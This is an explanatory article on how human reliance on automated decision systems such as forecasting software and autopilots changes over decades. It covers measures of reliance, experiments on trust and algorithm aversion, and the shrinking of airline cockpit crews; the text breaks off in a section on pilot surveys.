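# How human reliance on automated decision systems changes over decades

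## What reliance on a machine's decision means and how to measure it

An automated decision system is a machine or computer program that makes all or part of a decision. Examples include autopilots, credit-scoring software and programs that forecast a company's sales. People in aviation, finance and business planning have used such systems for forty to a hundred years, depending on the field. That is long enough to ask how far they handed decisions over, how long it took, and whether they stopped partway or took decisions back.

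Having an automated system is different from relying on it. *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2021) describes a pharmaceutical company whose managers had a forecasting program but, for years, changed most of its forecasts by hand. If asked, the managers would have said they used the software, but a count of the forecasts they left unchanged would have shown that they usually did not rely on its output. Fildes and Goodwin therefore distinguish accepting a system from accepting its output, and they point out that making forecasts easy to change makes planners happier with the program but also leads them to change more forecasts.

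### Trust, reliance and override

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's output without changing it. Lee and See (2004), in their review *Trust in automation*, describe trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. A pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, note that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Over decades, reliance without much trust is probably the more important case, since an employer or a contract can require staff to use a system whether or not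 they trust it.

An override is a person's change to, or rejection of, the machine's output in a particular case.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called relying on it too much misuse, and neglecting automation that would have helped disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Misuse often involves automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less well when it has usually been right. Disuse often involves algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less than people do.

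### How much the machine does, and who sets the rule

Machines also differ in how much of a task they take on. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided tasks into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system may do nearly all of one function and none of another. They set out ten levels of automation for choosing an action, which Gawron (2019) reproduces in *Automation in Aviation*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a long list of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless a person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts first and reports less afterwards as the level rises, until at level 10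 it decides and acts without involving people at all.

What counts as an override depends on the level of automation. When the machine offers a list of options, there is no single answer to reject. A person too busy to respond blocks the machine at level 5, where it needs approval, but lets it proceed at level 6, where it acts unless vetoed. Switching from approval to veto can therefore raise measured reliance immediately, even if people's opinion of the machine has not changed. From level 7 up, people can only undo or correct what the machine has already done, so a low override rate is poor evidence of confidence in it.

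Deciding a case also differs from setting the rule that decides cases. A loan officer who approves an application decides one case, while the manager who sets the minimum credit score decides thousands, most of which nobody will ever look at. Forecasting programs often allow both. A planner can type over next month's figure, or can change the program's settings and shorten the sales history until the figure looks right, as Fildes and Goodwin saw forecasters do. In the second case, the planner may leave the program's final figure unchanged even though human judgment largely produced it. So when people stop overriding individual cases, they may have given up control, or they may now exercise it by setting the rule.

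### Four gauges

Researchers who want to follow reliance over long periods have four main gauges to work with, and none of them is good enough alone.

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of decisions, or of working time, under machine control. Organisations often have this figure from their ordinary operating records. But it counts all decisions and all hours equally. An autopilot that flies the long middle of a trip controls a very high share of the time, even if the crew handles the few minutes that require most of the judgment. The measure also leaves out what people do with the machine's output.

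The override rate fills that second gap. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies. Staff at a food manufacturer changed 91% of the computer's forecasts, while staff at a national retailer changed about 8%. The retailer's staff may have trusted their software more, but they also had little time to check it. Four forecasters handled over 26,000 forecasts a week, which leaves about 22 seconds per forecast in a forty-hour week. A low override rate can reflect confidence or a lack of time, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings also tend to change more of the forecasts that come up early and approve later ones with little scrutiny.

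Staff numbers are another measure of reliance. Payroll records go back a long way and do not depend on anyone's opinion of the machine. Headcount also captures a kind of dependence that the override rate misses. Even if the retailer's four forecasters had lost all faith in their program, they could not have produced 26,000 forecasts a week without it. But staff numbers change for many other reasons, such as falling demand or a merger, and people may stay on the payroll while their work shifts from making decisions to monitoring the machine's. Cases per person is usually a better measure than headcount.

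The fourth measure is what people can still do unaided. Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task after a machine has taken it over, may stay invisible as long as the machine works. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) argues that clinicians may perform well with software that suggests diagnoses, and that neither trust nor reliance measures would necessarily reveal whether their own diagnostic reasoning was deteriorating. Finding out requires testing people without the machine, which is expensive and therefore rare. The result depends on which skill the test covers. Gawron reports a study by Casner and colleagues, who tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that they had kept their instrument scanning and manual control skills. They were worse at navigating without the flight computer and at recognizing failures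 when the automation was absent.

### Effective reliance

The first two gauges combine into a single figure, effective reliance, which is the share of all decisions that follow the machine unchanged:

**effective reliance = share of decisions sent to the machine × (1 − override rate)**

The override rate here covers only the decisions that went to the machine. For example, if an insurer sends 90% of its claims through a program and staff override the program in 60% of those claims, effective reliance is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36, or 36%. The insurer could truthfully report that it has automated 90% of its claims, even though people change or replace the result in most of them.

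The figure is most useful for comparing dates. Suppose that five years earlier the insurer sent half its claims to the program and staff overrode 20% of its decisions. Effective reliance was then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Use of the program has nearly doubled since then, but effective reliance has fallen.

Effective reliance gives every insurance claim the same weight, whatever its size, so if an insurer's staff override only the largest claims, the measure will overstate the share of money the machine decides. It also counts as reliance the cases where the person would have reached the machine's answer alone. Experimenters can get around this by asking for an answer before showing the machine's. Raees and Papangelis describe two common measures. The agreement fraction is how often the person agrees with the machine's advice, and the switch fraction is how often the person abandons a first answer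 after seeing the advice. The switch fraction comes closer to measuring the machine's influence. Neither takes account of who was right, so some newer studies look separately at people who start out wrong and switch to correct advice, and at people who start out right and keep their answer despite bad advice. Such measures need a known correct answer and a recorded first opinion, and workplaces seldom have both.

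### When a change is not a rejection

Effective reliance also counts any change as a complete override, even though many changes are tiny. Fildes and Goodwin summarise earlier work on four supply-chain companies, in which around a third of adjustments were less than 10%. Some of these seemed to Fildes and Goodwin to be slight tweaks made to show that the forecaster was still doing the job. A planner who changes a forecast from 1,000 units to 1,020 has accepted nearly all of it, but an override log counts that change the same way as a colleague's change from 1,000 to 2,000.

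Psychologists who study advice have a finer measure. In their standard procedure, as *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* sets it out, a person makes a first estimate, receives advice, and then gives a final estimate that may or may not differ. The weight of advice is how far the person moved, as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) ÷ (advice − own first estimate)**

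A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) give the example of someone who first says 150, hears 163 and settles on 155, for a weight of 5/13, or 0.38. If the planner above had privately expected 1,200 units before seeing the computer's 1,000, the final figure of 1,020 would have a weight of 0.9. The log would show an override even though the planner had almost fully adopted the computer's figure.

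With advice from other people, average weights commonly fall between 0.2 and 0.3, according to Himmelstein and Budescu. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) also found that people tend to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. Himmelstein and Budescu model advice-taking as a mixture of declining advice, adopting it outright and compromising, so an average of 0.25 could come from everyone moving a quarter of the way toward the advice or from one person in four adopting it outright. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. A larger problem for studying reliance over decades is that people at work usually see the machine's number first, and nobody records what they would have said without it.

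### Ratchet, oscillation and stall

Reliance can follow several paths over the years. In a ratchet, it rises and does not fall back, even after failures. In an oscillation, it rises, falls after a failure or disappointment, and may rise again. In a stall, it stops rising well short of full automation and stays there for years. Each path would produce a different pattern in the measures, roughly as follows.

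| Path | Share under machine control | Override rate | Staff | Unaided skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | Rises and holds after failures | Falls, or stays low | Shrinks and does not return | Declines |
| Oscillation | Rises, drops, may rise again | Jumps after failures, then eases | Shrinks, then partly returns | Declines, then partly recovers |
| Stall | Levels off, or rises while overrides cancel the gain | Stays high or steady | Roughly steady for the same workload | Largely survives through practice |

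Real cases will not match every cell. The staff and skill columns probably lag the others, since people can switch a program off in an afternoon but need months or years to hire and train replacements. That lag is one reason a ratchet might hold, because by the time the program fails, the people who could take over its work may have left.

Telling the paths apart takes a long record that includes serious failures and new software versions. A steady rise in reliance during years when nothing went wrong could be a ratchet or the first half of an oscillation, and only a serious failure followed by several more years of data would show which. Similarly, a three-year plateau may be a stall or just a pause before the next version of the software.

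### What long records leave out

Records that span decades are scarce, and the words in them change meaning. Gawron traces definitions of automation from one in 1956 that included any replacement of a person by a machine, through a complaint in 1980 that every definition depended on the system in question. Janssen, Donker and colleagues reviewed fifty years of one journal for *History and future of human-automation interaction* and found around 25 papers from the 1970s and 1980s on automated psychological tests. Few people would now call filling in a questionnaire on a screen automation. A count of "automated" tasks can therefore fall because people no longer think of the tasks as automated, even if machines still do them. Ordinary words can mislead too. The retailer's staff used "forecast" to mean a stock level that demand would seldom exceed, so some of their apparent corrections to the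 computer were estimates of a different quantity.

Missing data are harder to repair. The pharmaceutical company kept no record of its program's original forecasts, so Fildes and Goodwin had to approximate them with other software. They had not planned a long study, and went back years later to find new contacts. They could do this because the system had stayed in use. A company that drops a program after eighteen months is likely to leave much less evidence behind, so what survives comes disproportionately from systems that lasted, which probably makes oscillations look rarer than they were.

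Experiments do not fill the gap, because most last only a single session. de Jong observes that studies of AI-assisted decisions typically measure reliance immediately after exposure, which makes it impossible to know whether an effect persists. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who have no skills from a long career to lose and no employer's rules to follow. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of longer controlled trials, but these ran for three to twelve weeks and mostly concerned people's social and emotional ties to chatbots. Participants in such trials drop out, and those who remain may behave differently because they know researchers are logging their conversations.

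## How one person's trust rises and falls with experience

Reliance changes fastest within a single person, over minutes to months. Someone uses a machine, sees how well it does, and becomes more or less willing to use it again.

### The pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray ran the classic experiments on how trust changes with experience. In the first, published in 1992, volunteers ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust after each one, and a pump failed to respond properly on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault.

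According to Lee and See, a fault lowered operators' trust most when it first occurred but continued to lower it over the following trials, and recovery was also gradual. Trust came back if the fault was temporary, but if the fault persisted, trust kept falling until the operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. Operators who lost trust in one controller did not lose it in similar controllers that worked independently.

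In 1994 Lee and Moray added the operators' confidence in their own ability to run the plant by hand. Operators tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and to take manual control when they trusted themselves more. In the dissertation behind this work, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), Lee fitted a statistical model to the operators' choices. Trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three controllers. That is a close fit, but some of it comes from the standing biases, which experience with the plant did not produce.

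Because the rule compares two quantities, a small change in either can reverse the choice, and operators often chose fully automatic or fully manual control. The comparison also means that the same error can affect people differently. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced reliance more among drivers in a city they knew well. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system modelled on their own behaviour that performed exactly as well as they did.

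People do not always rely more on automation they trust more. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators perform four simulated tasks at once, with automation available for each. The aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used the automation. They handed over control more often in fast-changing tasks such as tracking, and were more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when their workload was high. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, but it gives reason for caution in using trust ratings to predict behaviour, particularly when people are busy.

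### Seeing an algorithm err

The plant's operators lost trust in equipment that had broken, but people also lose confidence in statistical models that are working as well as they can. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 361 people to play the part of a business-school admissions officer and predict how well real students had done. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same information. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases in which they saw the model's results, their own, or both, while a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten new cases, with a bonus of a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual result.

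People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. The pattern held in three further experiments that varied what people had seen. In two of these, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the smaller of those two, however, the effect was no longer statistically significant when Dietvorst and colleagues counted only the people who had seen the model do better.

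Seeing the model make mistakes lowered participants' confidence in it in all four experiments, while seeing a person make mistakes, usually larger ones, lowered confidence in the person in only one. Most participants who were equally confident in both chose the human, so the model had to seem clearly better to be chosen.

The outcomes in these tasks were also very hard to predict. A bonus of $1.78 out of a possible $10 means that the admissions model came within 5 percentiles of the truth less than a fifth of the time. Participants saw the model miss repeatedly, and they might not react the same way to one that was nearly always right. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would choose the algorithm if its advantage were large enough.

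People are much more willing to use a model if they can adjust its output, even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers told people that a model's predictions of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% accepted a model they couldn't adjust, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10 points, 71% by up to 5, and 68% by up to 2. On average, those allowed 10 points moved the forecasts by only 5, and those allowed 2 moved them by 1.33.

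An override log would record these small changes as rejections, yet the final forecasts were much closer to the model's than they would otherwise have been. In the first experiment, people who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 points differed from the model by 4.71 percentiles. The difference was 18.66 percentiles for people who had to either accept the model's forecasts unchanged or reject them, and who made their own forecasts without seeing the model's.

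### When people prefer the machine

Other experiments found the opposite of aversion. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people advice on tasks such as predicting romantic attraction and the popularity of songs. Lay people followed the advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the algorithm is compared with. Logg and colleagues mostly compared it with another person's advice, and the preference for it weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. The preference was also weaker among experienced forecasters, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. This fits the plant experiments, where self-confidence counteracted trust, and the aversion studies, where participants seemed more willing to bet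 on the model over a stranger than over themselves. But even when the alternative was a stranger, seeing the model err made participants less willing to choose it, so self-confidence cannot be the whole explanation.

Trust also depends on the task. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, that covered more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and the task did not need tailoring to an individual, as with forecasting a product's sales. They were averse to it when they thought it less capable. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analyzed 440 results from two decades of experiments and found a slight average aversion among consumers, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is too small to be a good guide to any particular workplace. They argue that the aversion varies widely with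 context, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers study it.

### Complacency

People become averse to automation after seeing it make errors, but complacency makes them notice fewer errors. Lee and See review experiments in which people monitored automation that rarely failed. People caught almost all the failures when monitoring was their only task, but missed more when they had other tasks at the same time, as most operators do. Parasuraman and two colleagues had found this in 1993, and follow-up studies found the same with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, so inexperience and an unrealistic failure rate are unlikely explanations.

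Lee's dissertation also found that operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it. Together these findings suggest a loop in which a person who trusts a machine watches it less, notices fewer faults, and so trusts it more. Lee and See attribute a more charitable reading to Moray. Attention is limited, so if failures are rare, it may be sensible to look elsewhere most of the time and accept missing a few. On either reading, trust can rise even if the machine doesn't improve.

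The effect is at least partly reversible. In one flight simulation, handing a monitoring task back to people for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures.

### A toy model

A toy model with invented numbers helps to show how gains and losses of trust add up. Let T be a person's trust, from 0 to 1. After each success, T rises by 0.05(1 − T), a twentieth of the remaining distance to full trust. After each error, it falls by 0.3T, or 30% of its current value. If the machine errs on a fraction e of decisions, expected gains and losses balance when

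**(1 − e) × 0.05(1 − T) = e × 0.3T**

which gives

**T = (1 − e) ÷ (1 + 5e)**

Trust settles around 0.94 when the machine's error rate is 1%, and around 0.60 when it is 10%. A single error lowers trust more in the better machine, from 0.94 to 0.66 compared with 0.60 to 0.42 in the worse one, because trust starts higher. But trust in the better machine has time to recover, which takes about 35 successes in a row, while the worse machine makes another mistake every ten decisions or so. Better machines therefore raise settled trust, and usually reliance with it, even if people lose a lot of trust after every error.

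Yang and colleagues gave 75 people 40 picture-recognition problems each, with an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. For each problem, participants answered, saw the aid's advice, answered again, learned whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust in the aid out of 100. Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

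| Error rate | Settled trust in the toy model | Trust after 40 problems, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | not tested |
| 5% | 0.76 | not tested |
| 10% | 0.60 | 81.6 out of 100 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 73.8 out of 100 |
| 30% | 0.28 | 56.6 out of 100 |

In both columns, trust falls as errors become more common, but the real participants were more forgiving. The toy model's penalty for an error is six times its reward for a success. A ratio between about 1.4 and 2 would come close to the experimental ratings, assuming those ratings had settled by the end of the experiment.

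The model treats all errors alike, but some errors reduce people's trust more than others. Trust fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led someone to give up a correct answer, but by only 3.7 when they ignored the advice and got the problem right. Lee and See also report that a small, unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large, constant one, since people can learn to correct for a constant error.

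It also assumes that people notice every error. Suppose a machine errs 10% of the time but a complacent operator catches only one error in ten and counts the rest as successes. The operator sees an error rate of 1%, and trust settles at 0.94 instead of 0.60.

Finally, the model assumes that people keep watching the machine. Take someone whose self-confidence is 0.7 on the same scale and who uses a machine with a 1% error rate. One error lowers trust to 0.66, so the person switches to manual. Three more successes would bring trust back above 0.7, but the person can't see any while the machine is off. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust in the plant experiments did not fully recover when the automation improved.

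Such an impression can last even when the system improves. In an experiment by Dalhousie University's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, an aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, yet its users' trust kept falling to the end. The lab had not told them how well the aid was doing, and its researchers suspect that people decided early that it was unreliable and stopped checking. In a second experiment, the aid started at 70% reliability and trust rose.

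### The same people over time

Few studies follow professionals for long enough to see whether these laboratory patterns last. One exception is a 2025 field study by Kahr and colleagues, which followed logistics experts working with an AI planning system. As de Jong summarises it, the experts came to trust the system over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Their trust depended partly on good performance, but also on the system's transparency and consistency and on their own values. This is some evidence against the idea that professionals abandon a tool for good once they have seen it fail, though people who still work with a system after a long time are also the most likely to have accepted its flaws.

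Kahr and colleagues had earlier asked people to make a series of legal decisions with AI advice, and found that trust depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation it gave and when its errors came. The toy model does not reproduce the effect of timing, because trust in the model settles at the same level whether the errors come early or late.

More recent work suggests that trust changes intermittently rather than in small, regular steps. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed data from 240 people who each made 30 decisions with AI help, on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate did not change. When it did, the average change was about the size given by Bayes' rule, the standard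 formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Averaged over all cases, estimates seemed to change only half as much.

People were more likely to change their answers after larger surprises. So the smooth curve in a model like the one above may describe a group better than any individual in it. One person may hold the same opinion through several successes and failures and then revise it all at once. Biswas and colleagues caution that some people who repeated an answer may have rounded away a small shift in opinion.

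### Why trust cannot explain changes over decades

Trust adjusts to experience quickly. In the toy model with a 1% error rate, trust closes half the gap to its settled level in about 13 decisions, so someone who makes 20 decisions a day would be very close to that level within a week. Even if real trust moved a hundred times more slowly, it would settle in about two years. A rise in reliance that lasts thirty years must have some other cause. The machine may keep getting better, in which case trust rises soon after the error rate falls, but the workforce and its rules also change.

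An organisation's average reliance on a system can rise through staff turnover, even if nobody changes their mind. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, only about one in eight of the original employees will remain after twenty years. People who remember an early, unreliable version of the system leave, and their replacements start with the current version and probably judge it by what it does now.

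When an employer requires staff to run every case through a program, their trust in the program can affect only how often they override it and how carefully they check its output, and only if they have the authority and time to do so.

Experienced operators can lose their manual skills through lack of practice, as pilots sometimes do, but newcomers may never learn to do the work by hand. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an operator who takes over from an automatic system needs manual skill to steady the process and an understanding of it to diagnose the fault. Experienced operators could change a plant's settings smoothly with very few actions, unlike inexperienced ones.

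Newcomers can be more confident in themselves than experienced workers, and so rely on the machine less. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, students were more self-confident than professional pilots and less willing to hand tasks to automation, apparently because the pilots were more used to it. But confidence affects reliance only when people can choose whether to use the machine. Someone who cannot do the job without it will keep using it even after losing trust in it.

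## Airliners: smaller crews, more autopilot and weaker hand-flying

Airline cockpits provide one of the longest records of people working with automation as the crews, the rules and the automation all changed. Airliners have carried autopilots since the 1930s. Crews have since shrunk from as many as five people to two, which became standard in the 1980s, and automation now controls the aircraft for most of each flight. But pilots still make most landings by hand, and airliners still need two pilots.

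### What moved to the machine

The first autopilots kept an aircraft steady. Lawrence Sperry, an American inventor, demonstrated one near Paris in 1914 by flying past judges with his hands in the air. Gyroscopes sensed when the aircraft tilted or turned, and the autopilot moved the control surfaces to correct it. Airlines adopted autopilots in the 1930s because holding a heading for hours is tiring. The pilots still decided where to go and did nearly everything else by hand.

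In automatic landing, the autopilot follows radio beams from the runway and raises the nose just before touchdown. A British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers in June 1965. The airline wanted to keep flying in fog, and poor visibility is still the main reason to use the system. Sixty years later, pilots land by hand in most weather, partly because automatic landing needs suitable ground equipment and wider spacing between aircraft.

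The flight management computer, which entered airline service on the Boeing 767 in 1982, took over navigation. Before departure, pilots enter the route as a series of points with courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer works out distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position, and steers the autopilot from each point to the next. It works with the autothrottle, which sets engine power, and the flight director, which shows pilots on a display which way to steer. With the flight director on, a pilot can therefore fly by hand while the computer works out most of what the pilot needs to do.

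The Airbus A320 introduced envelope protection in 1988. In normal operation, its computers limit the pilot's commands so that the aircraft cannot bank too steeply or stall (lose lift because the wings meet the air at too sharp an angle).

### From five people to two

On a long route in the 1940s, an airliner might have a captain, a copilot and three specialists in the cockpit. The specialists disappeared one at a time over about forty years.

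| Specialist | Work | Replacement | Gone from most new airliners by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Sending and receiving Morse code | Voice radio that pilots could use themselves | 1950s |
| Navigator | Finding the aircraft's position from stars and radio signals | Doppler radar and inertial navigation | Early 1970s |
| Flight engineer | Managing engines, fuel and electrical power | Automatic control and warning systems | 1980s |

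The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approved the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but union agreements kept a third crew member in the cockpit at United and some other US airlines until the early 1980s. In 1981 the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, threatened to strike over the next generation of two-pilot jets. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force on crew size, and the union agreed to accept its findings. In July the task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly aircraft such as the Boeing 757 and 767, and that safety did not justify adding a third person.

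Boeing had already started building some 767s with a flight engineer's station, and it converted them to the two-pilot layout. Ansett, an Australian airline, kept flight engineers on its 767s for years. But in 1989 the Boeing 747-400 entered service with a two-pilot cockpit, and soon even the largest new long-haul airliners had no seat for an engineer. Airlines did not bring flight engineers back after later accidents, so up to this point crews had only become smaller.

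### Why the crew has stayed at two

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights by any jet airliner, or by any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. According to the news site Travel Tomorrow, the manufacturers Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Both would still be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing. Airlines now carry a third or fourth pilot on the longest flights so that the crew can take turns sleeping, and flying the cruise with one pilot could reduce the number needed. Airbus said its new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better.

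EASA was initially fairly open to the idea. In February 2023 it ruled out flights with only one pilot on board by 2030, but was considering letting one pilot handle the controls alone during cruise from as early as 2027, according to Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030*. It also commissioned a study from Dutch and German aerospace research centres. The resulting *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that solo cruise would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The study drew on earlier literature, interviews, a large survey, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators with solo periods of about two and a half hours.

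One problem was how to detect that a lone pilot had fallen ill. In a simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, a second pilot in the next seat took 90 seconds on average to notice. The sensors they reviewed were less accurate than a person, especially if the pilot was only partly impaired.

The resting pilot may not be much help at first either. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, so the experimental procedure barred the resting pilot from acting or joining in decisions for the first 15 minutes. Most participants in one experiment found the rule hard to follow. They doubted, for example, that a captain who woke during an emergency would wait.

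A lone pilot also has nobody to check their work. In one simulated flight, the pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to and didn't correct the mistake until their colleague came back and they worked through the decision together. Toilet breaks were also a difficulty, since healthy pilots need one a little more than every two hours on average.

These findings do not show that solo cruise is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of all the systems they planned to use. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut a rest short, although the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. Pilots already fly alone for up to 45 minutes while a colleague naps in the next seat. Rutten and colleagues also expected little economic benefit from solo cruise unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours,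 and they found no sign that regulators would.

In January 2025, a few months before the final report, EASA moved its target date for a decision from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). EASA now plans to develop "smart cockpit" technology, such as systems that monitor pilots' alertness, for two-pilot crews. It will consider smaller crews only if experience with two pilots shows that the technology makes flying safer.

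Pilots' unions oppose the idea altogether. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argues that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but cannot make up for a missing pilot. In ALPA's *RCO Update the Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025), the union's president recalled talk of an A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026 and said the push had stalled. The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, and the manufacturers in selling aircraft, but ALPA's account of the stalled push fits the regulator's timetable.

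Solo cruise made little progress in 2026. In October, *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) reported that nearly 77% of pilots surveyed by a European pilots' association had had a microsleep, a brief involuntary lapse into sleep, in the cockpit within the previous four weeks. Manufacturers could use this finding to argue that pilots need proper rest, while unions could use it to argue against ever leaving one pilot alone. In December, the International Transport Workers' Federation brought cabin crew, air traffic controllers and engineers into the pilots' campaign, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

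On 29 September the US regulator, the FAA, even ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly some smaller aircraft, including several models of Cessna Citation business jet (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). The exemption was 40 years old and covered roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

EASA has not ruled out more automation in the long run. Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that the agency extended its guidance on artificial intelligence in June 2026 to cover advanced systems whose user may be remote or absent. But the cockpit system among the finalists in EASA's AI competition that September was a decision aid, and its maker stressed that the pilot still makes the decisions.

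The second pilot is probably harder to replace than the specialists were. A navigator had a defined task and became unnecessary once a machine could do it well enough. The second pilot's most important work is catching the first pilot's mistakes and taking over if the first pilot can't continue. Engineers cannot list in advance everything that this might involve, and regulators want proof that a replacement would do it equally well. So crew size, which fell for decades, has stopped falling.

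### How much of a flight is automatic

Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots use automated systems 90% of the time, and this is the figure people usually quote. They gave the estimate to auditors for *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the US Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. The officials said that no industry-wide analysis had checked the estimate. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their own pilots used the autopilot.

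A single percentage also doesn't fit both short and long flights. Hand-flying 10% of the time would mean six minutes on a one-hour flight but an hour on a ten-hour flight, much more than long-haul pilots report. In a survey described by the New York Times in 2015, Boeing 777 pilots estimated that they flew by hand for about seven minutes in a typical flight, and Airbus pilots estimated about half that. Seven minutes is about 1.5% of an eight-hour flight. These are pilots' estimates rather than recordings, but they suggest that 90% is too low a figure for autopilot use on long-haul flights.

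"Hand-flying" can also mean different things. A pilot may turn off the autopilot but leave the autothrottle and flight director on, or turn everything off and fly from the basic instruments, which pilots call flying on raw data. Casner, Geven and colleagues questioned 16 airline pilots for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Eleven at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two ever practised with everything off.

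Pilots' logbooks give a rough idea of how exposure to automation grew. In 1998, Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at one large US airline had spent about a quarter of their career flying hours in aircraft with flight management computers. For the 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in the 2014 study, the share was 73%. Neither group represents all pilots, but the difference is large for sixteen years.

Airspace rules contributed to the growth in autopilot use. Regulators cut the vertical gap between aircraft cruising above 29,000 feet from 2,000 feet to 1,000 to fit in more traffic, and airlines require pilots to use the autopilot to maintain it. By 2016 the FAA had also introduced more than 1,550 precise flight procedures that rely on automation. Seven of the ten busiest US airports greatly increased their use of such procedures for arrivals from 2010 to 2013. These changes gave pilots fewer opportunities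 to practice hand-flying.

### What pilots thought about it

Pilots noticed the risk to their skills early. Earl Wiener, a researcher working with NASA, surveyed pilots of the then-new Boeing 757 in a study published in 1989. In 1998, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward asked 757 and 767 pilots at another airline to respond to 15 statements from Wiener's survey. *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (1999) reports 562 usable replies to 2,909 questionnaires.

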